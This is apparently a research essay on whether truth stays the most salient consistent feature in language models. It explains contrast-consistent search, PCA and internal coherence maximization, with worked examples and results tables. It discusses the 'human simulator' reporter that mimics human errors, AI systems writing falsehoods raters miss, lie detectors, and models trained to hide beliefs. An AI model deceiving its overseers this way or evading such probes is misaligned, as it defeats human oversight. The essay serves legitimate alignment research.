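# Does truth stay the most prominent consistent feature as language models scale?

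## The bet that truth stands out inside a language model

Unsupervised elicitation methods extract a language model's own true/false judgments without using human labels. Researchers want such methods because models increasingly handle questions that people cannot check, and a model's answers don't reliably reflect what it has worked out. A base model has learned only to predict text, most of which people wrote. A post-trained model has been trained further as an assistant, typically on human demonstrations and ratings. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) pointed out that a model that imitates people may repeat their errors, and that a model that learns from ratings may write falsehoods the raters can't detect. They argued that a bigger model probably wouldn't fix this, because the fault lies in the training objective,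 not the model's capabilities.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described the problem with a story about an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and it carries out a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some footage looks good only because somebody has tampered with the camera. To predict that footage correctly, the prediction model must have registered the tampering somewhere. An obvious remedy is to train a further part of the network, a "reporter", to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The reporter would train only on situations simple enough for people to label with confidence, in the hope that it also answers honestly in situations they can't follow. This general approach is called easy-to-hard generalization.

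Two different reporters would do equally well in that training. Christiano and colleagues call them the direct translator and the human simulator. The direct translator converts the prediction model's representation of the vault into an answer. The human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would conclude, and gives that as its answer. The two agree on every easy question, so the training data give no basis for choosing between them. If the labellers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better, because it reproduces those mistakes.

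Language models can already outperform human labelers on at least one task. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) used pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was the man's. Human annotators got 60% right. A model that learned from correct labels got about 80%, and so did a model that learned from labels it had found through internal coherence maximization (ICM), a search for labels that the model finds mutually predictable and logically consistent. A model that learned from the annotators' labels scored lower than both.

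### Features, directions and stances

As a language model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The words "Paris is in France" produce thousands of them at each stage of the computation. A direction is a fixed weighting of these numbers whose total rises or falls with some property of the text. For example, one direction might give high totals for positive film reviews and low totals for negative ones. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that estimates a property of the text from its activations. Given the activations for "Penguins can fly", a probe for truth might output a 3% probability that the sentence is true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to inferring from a brain scan alone whether somebody believes the claim they are thinking about.

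They also offer a two-dimensional picture, in which the activations for each of a large batch of true and false statements are reduced to two numbers and plotted as a dot. The true statements may gather on one side and the false ones on the other, and an arrow from the false cluster to the true one is then a truth direction. The term means only that the direction separates true from false statements on the data it has been tested on.

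A feature is consistent if the labels it assigns obey logical rules, such as marking "cats are mammals" true and "cats are not mammals" false. Burns and colleagues use this property in a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). They write each question with two opposite answers ("Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No"), which form a contrast pair, and train a probe to give the two versions confident, opposite labels.

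Many things besides truth can be consistent in this sense. A stance is a set of true/false verdicts that belongs to one source, which may be the model itself, people in general, a particular user or a character. An astrologer's verdicts on claims about the planets form a stance, and they can be as consistent as an astronomer's. A persona is a character whose way of speaking and believing a model takes on, either from the conversation or through training. The helpful assistant in a chat window is a familiar example.

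Salience is how strongly a feature shapes a model's activations or predictions on a given dataset, and so how readily an unsupervised method finds it. Wen and colleagues tested a feature that lacked salience, using pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. Mentions of the sun are easy to notice, but they have nothing to do with what Llama 70B had learned about good poems. When they asked only for the better poem, the unsupervised method ICM did no better than guessing.

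### Three claims that are easy to run together

The bet succeeds only if a model represents truth, the representation is consistent, and it is more salient than every other consistent feature. Evidence for one of these conditions is easy to mistake for evidence for all three.

There is good evidence that language models represent whether plain factual statements are true. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a single direction inside the model Qwen3-32B, using four labelled sets of 354 statements: claims about cities, Spanish–English translations, and the negations of both. The study then tested the direction, unchanged, on 200 new statements in each of 15 models. AUROC ranged from 0.94 to 1.00. This measures the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

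A truth probe should also handle negation consistently. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that another team trained on simple facts without negated sentences. Accuracy was above 80% on a dataset of common facts, but it fell to between 40% and 60% once they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", even when the probes had received some training on other negated sentences. The probes had detected a feature that accompanied truth in the original data but not in negated sentences. The direction in *Social Priors*, which did have negations in its training data, handled negation better. Some of the study's models had learned from texts describing one of four rival worlds. In all 12 cases the study could test, negating a claim from a model's own world lowered its score, and negating claims from the other three worlds raised theirs.

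Both claims can be disputed. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) examined 16 open models and found that common probing methods give no reliable direction that transfers. They also found that the models encode truth and falsehood asymmetrically, and that a separate signal marks statements that are neither. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a direction can work well on one set of unseen statements and badly on another. But "the model represents truth" is best read as a claim about particular kinds of statement until someone shows that it holds more widely.

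Now grant both claims in full. Salience can still fail, and a small invented case is enough to see how. Suppose a model reads 1,000 yes-no questions, each with a note of the answer that a user expects, and the user is right half the time. For each question, subtract the activations for the "No" version from those for the "Yes" version, and suppose the difference comes down to two numbers:

$$d = (t,\; 3u)$$

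Here $t$ is +1 if "Yes" is correct and −1 otherwise, while $u$ is +1 if the user expects "Yes" and −1 otherwise. Swapping the two answers flips the sign of both numbers, so both features are perfectly consistent. A probe trained on correct labels would read the first number and get all 1,000 questions right. A method without labels might instead look for the direction in which the differences vary most. The variance is 1 along the first number and 9 along the second, so this method picks the second and returns the user's opinion, which is correct on 500 questions.

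Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, found a similar result in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They ended each prompt about a film review with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Label-free methods then did no better than chance at classifying the reviews as positive or negative. In a plot of the activations, the reviews still grouped by sentiment, but less prominently than by the random word.

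### What is true, what the model believes, what people believe

What a model believes is harder to determine than whether the diamond is on its pedestal, which depends only on the vault. Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses to work out what to write. They say the tag should be reasonably accurate and coherent, work the same way across subjects, and actually guide the output. A tag can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree, and they leave open whether language models have anything that qualifies.

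*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses something easier to measure, the model's "default belief", which is whatever its helpful-assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. The study sampled five answers to each question and threw out the questions on which the assistant got the facts wrong. That makes sense in a test of lie detectors, but it also removes the questions on which the model's belief differs from the truth. *Social Priors* shows that the two can differ, since the truth direction matched whichever of four worlds the model had learned, and the four can't all be the real one.

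Detecting a model's beliefs remains hard even when the model was trained to hold them. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say, and confirmed those beliefs from the models' written reasoning. Detectors that read activations had done better on more capable models when the models were prompted to lie, but their performance dropped sharply on the 13 trained models. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

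Models seem to represent what people believe separately from what is true, in at least some cases. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained one probe to separate true statements from false ones, and another to separate claims that people of a past era believed from false claims that they didn't. The two probes' directions were nearly at right angles, so they had little in common. However, according to the paper, the truth probe may respond to how coherent or likely a statement sounds.

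The blog-post experiment included all three kinds of verdict. The bloggers had reported whether they were men or women, and the model's best verdicts agreed with those reports about 80% of the time. The annotators' labels agreed with the reports on 60% of pairs, although Wen and colleagues say the labels were perfectly consistent.

Experiments like that one are rare because the experimenter must have answers that the human judges lack. Researchers usually test probes on questions people can answer, which limits the tests to settled, unambiguous facts. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a test set can't include claims such as "humans have free will", though a model's views on such claims are among those we would most like to know. For the claims that can be included, truth largely coincides with what most Westerners believe, what scientists accept and what anyone can look up.

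Such a test is a poor way to distinguish a probe that reads the model's beliefs from one that reads human beliefs. If people are right about 98 of 100 test questions and the model is right about 97, a probe that reads human belief perfectly scores 98% and one that reads the model's belief perfectly scores 97%. The wrong probe ranks first, by a margin too small to notice. Benchmarks built around common misconceptions help somewhat because they include questions where popular belief is false, but they can't distinguish truth from the beliefs of whoever wrote the answer key.

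Researchers look for truth inside language models so that they can use it on tasks where they have no known correct answers to check against. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, give the example of catching AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. They warn that a method that has found the wrong feature could keep giving confident answers on such tasks, with no sign of trouble until it fails catastrophically.

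### Few rivals or many

Collin Burns, who co-led the work on CCS, thinks truth has a special structure that few other features in a language model are likely to share, and the method relies on this idea. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Burns expects some other features of this kind to exist, but few enough that a researcher could list them all and identify the one that represents the model's knowledge. This could work even if truth were not the strongest feature on every dataset, as long as it were on the list. For that, the model must be able to evaluate whether an input is true and must actually do so as it processes it. Burns and colleagues say it is not clear when those conditions hold.

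Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, expect many features besides the model's knowledge to satisfy the consistency properties of knowledge. Features for the beliefs associated with different political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people would naturally do so, and all would be useful for predicting text from the internet. Stricter consistency tests would rule out a distraction like "Banana" but could still let through the beliefs of other agents. They present this as a conjecture about future methods, since their experiments cover only existing ones. They accept that the most prominent feature could turn out to be the model's knowledge, but they know of no theoretical reason to expect it.

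## How label-free methods choose a feature

CCS relies on the idea that few features besides truth obey the rules of logic. The details of the method show how far those rules determine which feature it finds.

### Contrast-consistent search, step by step

CCS starts from contrast pairs. Burns and colleagues give the model a film review twice, once followed by "the sentiment of this example is positive" and once by the same sentence ending in "negative". They record the activations at the end of each text. One text must be true and the other false, but CCS is not given labels showing which.

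The two texts differ most obviously in their last word, which doesn't depend on the review. To remove this difference, CCS averages the activations of all the "positive" texts and subtracts that average from each of them, then does the same with the "negative" texts. For example, if one activation averages 7 over the "positive" texts and 2 over the "negative" ones, a glowing review might produce 7.5 and 1.6, and a scathing one 6.6 and 2.3. After the subtraction, these become +0.5 and −0.4 for the glowing review, and −0.4 and +0.3 for the scathing one. For both reviews, the value is now above zero for the true text and below zero for the false one.

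This step, called normalization, works best when the right answers are about evenly split, as they were in every dataset that Burns and colleagues used. If "positive" were right for 90% of the reviews, the average over the "positive" texts would mostly be an average over true texts, and subtracting it would remove much of the signal for truth. A feature that takes the values +1 and −1 equally often has a variance of 1, but at a 90–10 split its variance is only 0.36. The post *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that imbalance can make CCS fail. It also questions whether the method is unsupervised, since balancing a dataset requires knowing the answers.

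Next comes the probe, which squeezes a weighted total of the activations into a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the text is true. Call this number $p^+$ for the "Yes" (or "positive") text and $p^-$ for the "No" text. Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

$$L = \underbrace{\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min(p^+, p^-)^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

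Say the probe gives a probability of 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to "Are cats mammals? No". The two probabilities should add up to 1 but add up to 1.1, so the consistency term is 0.1² = 0.01. The smaller probability should be 0 but is 0.2, so the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04. The loss for this pair is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

Neither term is enough alone, because a useless probe can bring the consistency term to zero by outputting 0.5 for every text, or the confidence term to zero by outputting 0 for every text. With both terms, the first probe has a loss of 0.25 per pair and the second a loss of 1. The result of training also depends on the random starting weights, so Burns and colleagues trained each probe ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. To answer a question, they average $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$. For the cats this gives 0.85, which means "Yes".

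Training a CCS probe sorts texts into two groups without determining which group is the true one, and a probe with every verdict reversed can have just as low a loss. Burns and colleagues tried both readings on the test questions and kept the more accurate one, which requires correct labels and guarantees every probe a score of at least 50%. They also described a way to identify the true group without labels. If two statements fall into opposite groups, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" must produce a false statement. Whichever group the joined statement falls into is the false group. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky and colleagues, 2023) used this kind of logic to make CCS fully unsupervised. However, this check only settles which group to call true. A false but consistent stance would also pass it, since someone who thinks the earth is flat also rejects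 "the earth is flat and the earth is round".

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after an adjustment that made both labels equally common, and probes trained on correct labels averaged 83.7%.

### Any yes/no property can reach the minimum loss

The loss doesn't use the right answers. Suppose a character called Alice gives her opinion of each review, and a probe responds only to whether the last word of the text matches her opinion. It outputs 0.99 when the word matches and 0.01 when it doesn't. The two numbers add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero, and the confidence term is 0.01² = 0.0001. This loss is 500 times smaller than the loss for the cats, and it stays the same even if Alice is wrong about half the reviews.

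Farquhar and colleagues proved that the same holds for every yes/no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. Their first theorem states that, for any such property, some probe has the lowest possible loss and gives verdicts that match the property exactly. For the even-letter property, this probe outputs 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text when the number of letters is even, and the reverse when it is odd. Every pair of outputs adds up to 1 and contains a 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. A real probe can't output exactly 0 or 1, but it can come as close as its weights allow.

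A second theorem shows that any probe's verdicts can be changed at will without changing its loss. To change a verdict, one replaces each probability in the pair with one minus itself, so 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. Under the original formula, this lowers the loss from 0.05 to 0.02, because the confidence term is small when either output is near 0, but not when one is near 1. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this by making the term also depend on $1 - p^+$ and $1 - p^-$. With the correction, the loss is 0.02 both before and after the change.

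These theorems show which probes exist, but training may never find those probes, and they may not be linear, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. The restriction to linear probes is less reassuring than it sounds, because a probe's training set can easily contain fewer examples than a model has activations, as Schouten and Bloem (2025) point out in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*. A linear probe with 4,000 weights can fit almost any labelling of 600 pairs, including one based on letter counts, but the labelling will carry over to new questions only if the model represents the property it is based on.

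CCS probes that Burns and colleagues trained on Amazon product reviews transferred to the other datasets in their study, with an average accuracy of 71.8%. So training tends to find features that the model represents. But the loss doesn't distinguish between consistent features, so something else must determine which one a probe finds. According to Farquhar and colleagues, this depends on the prompt, the training procedure and the model, and no argument guarantees that any of these favors knowledge. In their experiments, the methods generally found the most prominent feature.

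### The main axis of variation does nearly as well

Results from principal component analysis (PCA), a much older technique, support this reading. PCA is the label-free method from the earlier example with a user's opinion. It subtracts the normalized "No" activations from the "Yes" activations, finds the main axis along which the differences vary, and classifies each question by which side of zero it falls on. It has no explicit consistency term. In the tests by Burns and colleagues, it averaged 70.1%, about one point below CCS. Emmons (2023), in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, used slightly different figures and put PCA at 97% of CCS's accuracy. He concluded that the contrast pairs account for almost all of CCS's performance.

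The subtraction explains why. A review's topic and length are the same in both texts, so they largely cancel, and what survives is whatever changes with the answer. Emmons makes this precise with a formula he credits to Nora Belrose. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the scores of the "Yes" and "No" texts along some direction. After normalization both average zero, and then

$$\mathrm{Var}(X - Y) = \underbrace{E[X^2] + E[Y^2]}_{\text{confidence}} \; \underbrace{-\; 2E[XY]}_{\text{consistency}}$$

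The first part is large when scores lie far from zero, and the second is large when the two texts get opposite scores. If the texts in each pair always score +1 and −1, the variance is 4. If they always score the same as each other, it is 0. PCA therefore rewards consistency as well as strength, so Farquhar and colleagues overstate the point when they describe it as ignoring consistency entirely. Doubling a feature's strength quadruples its variance.

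CCS and PCA also tend to give the same answers to the same questions. Two classifiers that are each 80% accurate and make errors independently would agree on 68% of questions, since both would be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than independent classifiers with the same accuracies would, in every model and dataset they tested.

Schouten and Bloem removed the two terms of the loss one at a time, using activations from Llama-2-7B. Without the consistency term, accuracy went from 93% to 94% on Amazon reviews and from 99% to 98% on statements about cities. Without the confidence term, it fell to 67% and 70%, respectively. The confidence term was originally meant to rule out probes that output 0.5 for everything, but accuracy stayed low when Schouten and Bloem tried ruling out those probes in other ways.

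They explain this by looking at directions along which the activations barely vary. A probe on such a direction outputs something near 0.5 for every text, so its outputs for each pair add up to about 1 regardless of what the texts say. The confidence term pushes the probe away from these directions and toward ones with high variance. When Schouten and Bloem trained probes on film reviews with the confidence term alone, the probes' directions had an average cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) of more than 0.5 with the main axis of the activations.

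The consistency term can still help CCS find truth. When Schouten and Bloem used the activations from the full stop at the end of each sentence, PCA scored 51% on the statements about cities and CCS scored 98%. Truth wasn't the strongest direction in the differences, but CCS found it. Presumably the consistency term ruled out a strong direction on which the two texts in a pair didn't get opposite scores. It can't rule out another feature whose scores are as opposite as truth's, such as a group's beliefs.

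Sometimes no single feature dominates. On a dataset of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, CCS's accuracy averaged 71% over 30 random starts, with a standard deviation of 14 points. Schouten and Bloem found that CCS is unreliable on datasets whose contrast pairs don't isolate one feature.

### A toy model with truth and human belief

An example with invented numbers shows what happens when truth competes with a feature that usually agrees with it. Suppose a model represents truth with strength $a$ and what most people believe with strength $b$, on perpendicular directions. As before, $t$ is +1 if "Yes" is correct and −1 otherwise. Let $h$ be +1 if most people would answer "Yes" and −1 otherwise. Both answers are equally common, and the majority's answer is correct for 90% of the questions, so the correlation between $t$ and $h$ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

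The difference between the two texts of a contrast pair is $(at, bh)$, and these differences have the covariance matrix

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} a^2 & 0.8ab \\ 0.8ab & b^2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 4.8 \\ 4.8 & 9 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{for } a = 2,\; b = 3.$$

PCA takes the eigenvector of this matrix with the largest eigenvalue. The eigenvalue is 11.91 and the eigenvector is (0.52, 0.85), so a question's score on the main axis is

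$$0.52 \cdot 2t + 0.85 \cdot 3h \approx 1.04\,t + 2.56\,h.$$

When people are right, the two parts have the same sign and the score is about +3.6 or −3.6. When people are wrong, the parts have opposite signs. The human-belief part is larger, so the score is about 1.5 in the direction of human belief. The method therefore matches human belief on every question and scores 90%, missing only the questions that people get wrong.

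If the strengths are swapped, so that $a = 3$ and $b = 2$, the score becomes $2.56\,t + 1.04\,h$. The method then follows truth on every question and scores 100%. Strengths of 3 and 2.9 would give the same accuracy, because the stronger feature decides every question on which the two disagree. Accuracy therefore jumps from 90% to 100% when truth becomes stronger than belief. Noise in real activations would make the jump more gradual.

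Consistency can't distinguish the two features, because both are perfectly consistent. A CCS probe could bring its loss close to zero on either direction with large enough weights, but the stronger feature needs smaller weights.

Test scores might not reveal the mistake either. A developer who sees 90% accuracy could easily put the remaining tenth down to hard questions.

### Internal coherence maximization

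ICM works with labels instead of activations. Wen and colleagues score each possible set of true/false labels mainly by mutual predictability. Hide one label, show the model all the other claims with their labels, and record the probability it gives to the hidden label. Do this for every label and add up the logarithms. Four labels that each get a probability of 0.9 score −0.42 in total, while four that each get 0.5 score −2.77. The second ingredient is a penalty for contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. The overall score is

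$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled claims}) \;-\; (\text{number of contradictions})$$

where $y_i$ is the label of claim $x_i$ and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. Wen and colleagues start with $\alpha = 50$ and sometimes lower it to speed up the search.

They illustrate the score with two pairs of opposing claims. One pair is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the reverse. The other is that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. The contradiction rule requires opposite labels within each pair, which leaves four possible labellings. Two are mixed, with either honesty and cheating or lying and correct code marked as more harmless. Within each of these, the labels don't predict each other well. The other two are coherent. One marks honesty and correct code as more harmless, and the other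 marks lying and cheating. What the model has learned about the word "harmless" makes the labelling with honesty and correct code more probable, which settles the sign that CCS leaves open.

A dataset of 2,000 claims has $2^{2000}$ possible labellings, far too many to try. ICM starts by randomly labelling about eight claims. It then picks another claim, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the existing labels, and repairs any contradiction by choosing the best-scoring consistent labels for the two claims involved. ICM keeps the new labels if $U$ goes up. If $U$ goes down by $\Delta$, it keeps them with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where the temperature $T$ starts at 10 and falls during the search. ICM therefore accepts a drop of 5 points 61% of the time at $T = 10$, but less than 1% of the time at $T = 1$. The search can return to claims it has already labelled and correct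 earlier mistakes. It needed between two and four rounds per claim on average.

Wen and colleagues then trained base models on the labels they had found. The table gives the resulting accuracy on three tasks: checking solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K), judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies (Alpaca).

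| Task | Trained on ICM labels | Trained on other labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's rating per pair) | 53.0% |

CCS fits a small probe to fixed activations, while ICM produces labels and retrains the model on them, so the gap between the two methods doesn't come only from the choice of feature.

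Wen and colleagues also used a variant of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies. They trained a reward model on these labels to score replies during further training, and used it to turn Claude 4 Sonnet's base model into an assistant. On average, the assistant matched one built with production-grade human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code, according to another reward model based on Claude 4 Opus.

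Wen and colleagues randomly corrupted correct labels until their accuracy matched that of ICM's labels. Models that saw ICM's labels as examples did substantially better than models that saw the corrupted ones. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task more closely. If so, ICM's errors aren't random but follow some pattern in that understanding. This is good if the pattern is close to the truth, but bad if it is a popular mistake.

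Logic plays the same supporting role in ICM as in CCS. Without the contradiction penalty, ICM did only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca it almost always gave every claim the same label. Wen and colleagues attribute ICM's success mainly to mutual predictability, which they offer as an answer to Farquhar and colleagues' objection that many features obey logical rules.

It answers the objection only if truth is easier to predict than its rivals. Suppose most people get 10 of 100 questions wrong, so labels based on truth and labels based on popular belief differ only on those 10. Suppose also that on each of the 10, given the other labels, the model assigns 60% probability to the popular answer and 40% to the true one. If we ignore any influence these 10 labels have on each other, the popular labelling scores higher by 10 × ln(0.6/0.4), or about 4 points before weighting. ICM would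 choose the popular answer on all 10 questions, much as the stronger feature determined every disputed label in the toy model.

Wen and colleagues designed their sun-poem test so that ICM would fail. Labels that always favored the poem mentioning the sun might well have scored highly, because a model that sees enough examples could pick up the pattern. But ICM gives each new claim the label that already seems most likely, and nothing in the words "better poem" suggests favoring the one that mentions the sun. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, adds that ICM gives limited control over the resulting model's behavior, so people still have to specify the task.

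This failure was fairly harmless, because the "right" answers reflected an arbitrary taste and ICM's labels may have reflected a sensible view of poetry. A false belief more salient than the truth would be more dangerous, and the poem experiment doesn't test for that.

### Simpler prompting recovers most of the gain

ICM's results may be weaker evidence about its objective than they first seem. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) broke the method into its parts and tested combinations that need less compute on the same datasets. They measured how much each combination closed the gap between a model's score unaided and its score with correct labels. If a model scores 60% unaided and 90% with correct labels, a method that reaches 84% has closed 80% of the gap.

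Just putting examples with random labels in the prompt already closed between 53% and 93% of it. These examples can't teach the model which answers are right, but they show it what the task is and what form an answer takes.

The best simple method was bootstrapping with consistency. The model first labels some claims without examples. It then labels another batch using eight of those guesses as examples, and the new guesses become examples in a longer prompt. Between rounds, the researchers remove contradictions by keeping the answer in which the model is most confident. With prompting, this method closed 83–100% of the gap, and with training on the labels, it closed 91–99%. The method doesn't optimize mutual predictability directly, but choosing each label in light of earlier ones probably raises it.

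Correct labels regained their advantage when Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000. Accuracy with correct labels rose by around 10 points, while the simple methods mostly didn't improve and some fell to 50–55%. They think that larger training runs teach a model new things, whereas unsupervised methods can only bring out what it has already learned. They didn't test ICM on the larger training set.

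They also had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples, even though Wen and colleagues had confirmed the settings. Stopping at the peak would have required correct labels to identify it. However, Wen and colleagues report that one of their coauthors replicated the findings with separate code on a different model. Part of ICM's apparent gain may come from a stray space at the end of the original prompts. Llama models tend to continue such prompts with a number, which may have lowered the scores of the models ICM was compared with.

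TruthfulQA is the most relevant dataset for whether ICM prefers truth to human belief, because people often answer its questions with popular errors. ICM's score of 90.9% there suggests that it prefers truth, but Shrivastava and colleagues found that the consistency rule for this dataset uses the answer key. The rule requires two answers to the same question to have the same label whenever the key gives them the same label. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and the candidate answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four are wrong, so if the model labels one of them false, the rule requires it to label the other three false too. ICM did only moderately worse on TruthfulQA without any consistency rule, so the use of the key probably explains a modest part of the score.

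Shrivastava and colleagues also adapted mutual predictability into a method for training probes, and it did about as well as CCS. They see both methods as finding the split with the widest gap between two groups. Both will look excellent on datasets where the widest gap is between true and false statements.

The datasets in these tests favored the techniques because their labels were roughly balanced, every example had an objective answer, and no common feature was more salient than the truth. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect their techniques to draw superhuman knowledge out of very powerful base models, because the techniques may fail where a consistent and salient human belief is wrong. Canavan and colleagues, a group with many of the same members, later tested datasets with features more salient than truth and found no technique that was reliable on them.

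## Why learning to predict text could make truth prominent

CCS and ICM both tend to return whichever split a model represents most strongly or predicts most easily. A base model is trained only to predict text, so the split between true and false should become prominent only if it helps the model do that.

### Burns's argument and Christiano's reply

Burns thinks that representing whether text is true helps a model predict what comes next, and that this will still help when models can answer many questions that no person can. If a prompt gave such a model twenty of these questions, each followed by its correct answer, and then a twenty-first, Burns predicts that the model would continue with the correct answer, because twenty correct answers make another one likely. To do so, the model must represent that the answers so far are correct. Truth would then be useful for prediction in the way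 that sentiment is. Language models do represent sentiment, and a review that starts angrily will probably go on angrily.

Tracking what a well-informed author would say could be just as useful to a model as tracking what is true, since the two lead to nearly the same predictions on most human writing. Reports of outcomes are a partial exception, because predicting an election report well means getting the result right, whatever people had expected. Burns accepts that models probably track what a well-informed author would say by default in many settings. When CCS came out, he guessed that the truth-like features in existing models corresponded, very roughly, only to what a person would say is true. But he expects truth itself to improve prediction in at least some settings, such as the prompt with twenty answers. If a model didn't represent truth by default, developers might get it to do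 so through training, or with a prompt suggesting that a truthful, superhumanly knowledgeable author wrote the text.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the story about the diamond, agreed that the model would probably continue with correct answers and that it would represent the truth in some sense, since it must get those answers from somewhere. He considered it an open question whether reporting the truth is simpler than using everything the model knows to give whichever answer lowers the training loss, as the human simulator does. If a single direction in the activations gives the truth, reporting it is much simpler than almost any way of cheating. But Christiano saw less reason to expect such a direction for things that the model understands and people don't.

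Burns has a related worry that a model might not apply its superhuman knowledge to the sentences it reads. He compares such a model to MuZero, a game-playing system whose superhuman concepts have no connection to language.

Both men still thought the hopeful outcome more likely. Christiano gave better than even odds that reporting the truth is the simpler option, at least for some time after models pass human level. Burns's claim was slightly different. He gave odds of about 75–80% that future models will represent the truth of superhuman statements much as current ones represent features correlated with the truth of ordinary statements, or that developers could easily make them do so. Most of that probability came from developers being able to make it happen, so he was much less confident that ordinary training would produce such representations.

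### One false statement makes another more likely

Tracking truth may help a model predict ordinary text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues propose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a writer who says that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to add that the earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore predict the second better.

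They checked for this clustering in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled each mention of an event. About 2.1% of the mentions were labelled "certainly false". If these were spread at random, two mentions from the same article would both have that label 0.044% of the time, but the actual rate was 0.090%. This is weaker support than it looks, because these labels record whether an event happened according to the article. An accurate report that a strike never happened would also contain an event labelled "false".

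The advantage to a model is easier to calculate in an artificial language. Each text in it has four parts: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". In a fraction $\rho$ of the texts both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. When there are many possible attributes, a model that works out from the first pair which kind of text it is reading saves, on average,

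$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits in predicting the last attribute. The saving is largest, at 1 bit, when half the texts are true. If 99% are true, it falls to 0.08 bits. Most of this comes from the false texts, where a model that ignores the first pair puts 99% of its probability on an attribute that probably won't appear.

Even this small improvement in prediction was enough for a truth direction to form. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, a minimal version of the network used in language models, on texts of which 99% were true. It memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches of training examples, and then confidently predicted the correct second attribute even when the first was false. A truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, and at about the same time the network became less confident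 in the correct second attribute when the first was false. The direction took longer to form when 99.9% of the texts were true, and never formed when all of them were.

The network detects a false pair by comparing the attribute it has memorized with the one it reads. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose it represents "France" as (1, 0), "Paris" as (−1, 0) and "Rome" as (0, −1). It averages the subject and attribute vectors, then appends a constant 1. "France, Paris" gives (0, 0, 1) because the two vectors cancel out, while "France, Rome" gives (0.5, −0.5, 1). Layer normalization, which is unrelated to the normalization in CCS, then scales every vector to the same length. If that length is 1, the first vector stays the same and the second becomes (0.41, −0.41, 0.82). The last number is now 1 for the true pair and 0.82 for the false one, so it serves as a truth direction.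 The same scaling also strengthens the network's prediction of the next attribute after a true pair.

Some of this carries over to real language models. Ravfogel and colleagues had Llama 3 8B complete sentences about which languages people speak. The correct word was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting the activations at one layer toward the true side of the truth direction tended to raise the correct word's probability again, which suggests that this direction affects what the model writes.

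They also tested versions of Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, saved at different points in its training. The model had to complete a factual statement that followed other statements, either all true or all false. They used a linear probe on the model's activations to predict whether the earlier statements were true or false. The last column below shows how much more uncertain the model was about the final word (measured by entropy) when the earlier statements were false.

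| Training step | Facts completed correctly | AUROC of the probe | Extra uncertainty after false context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
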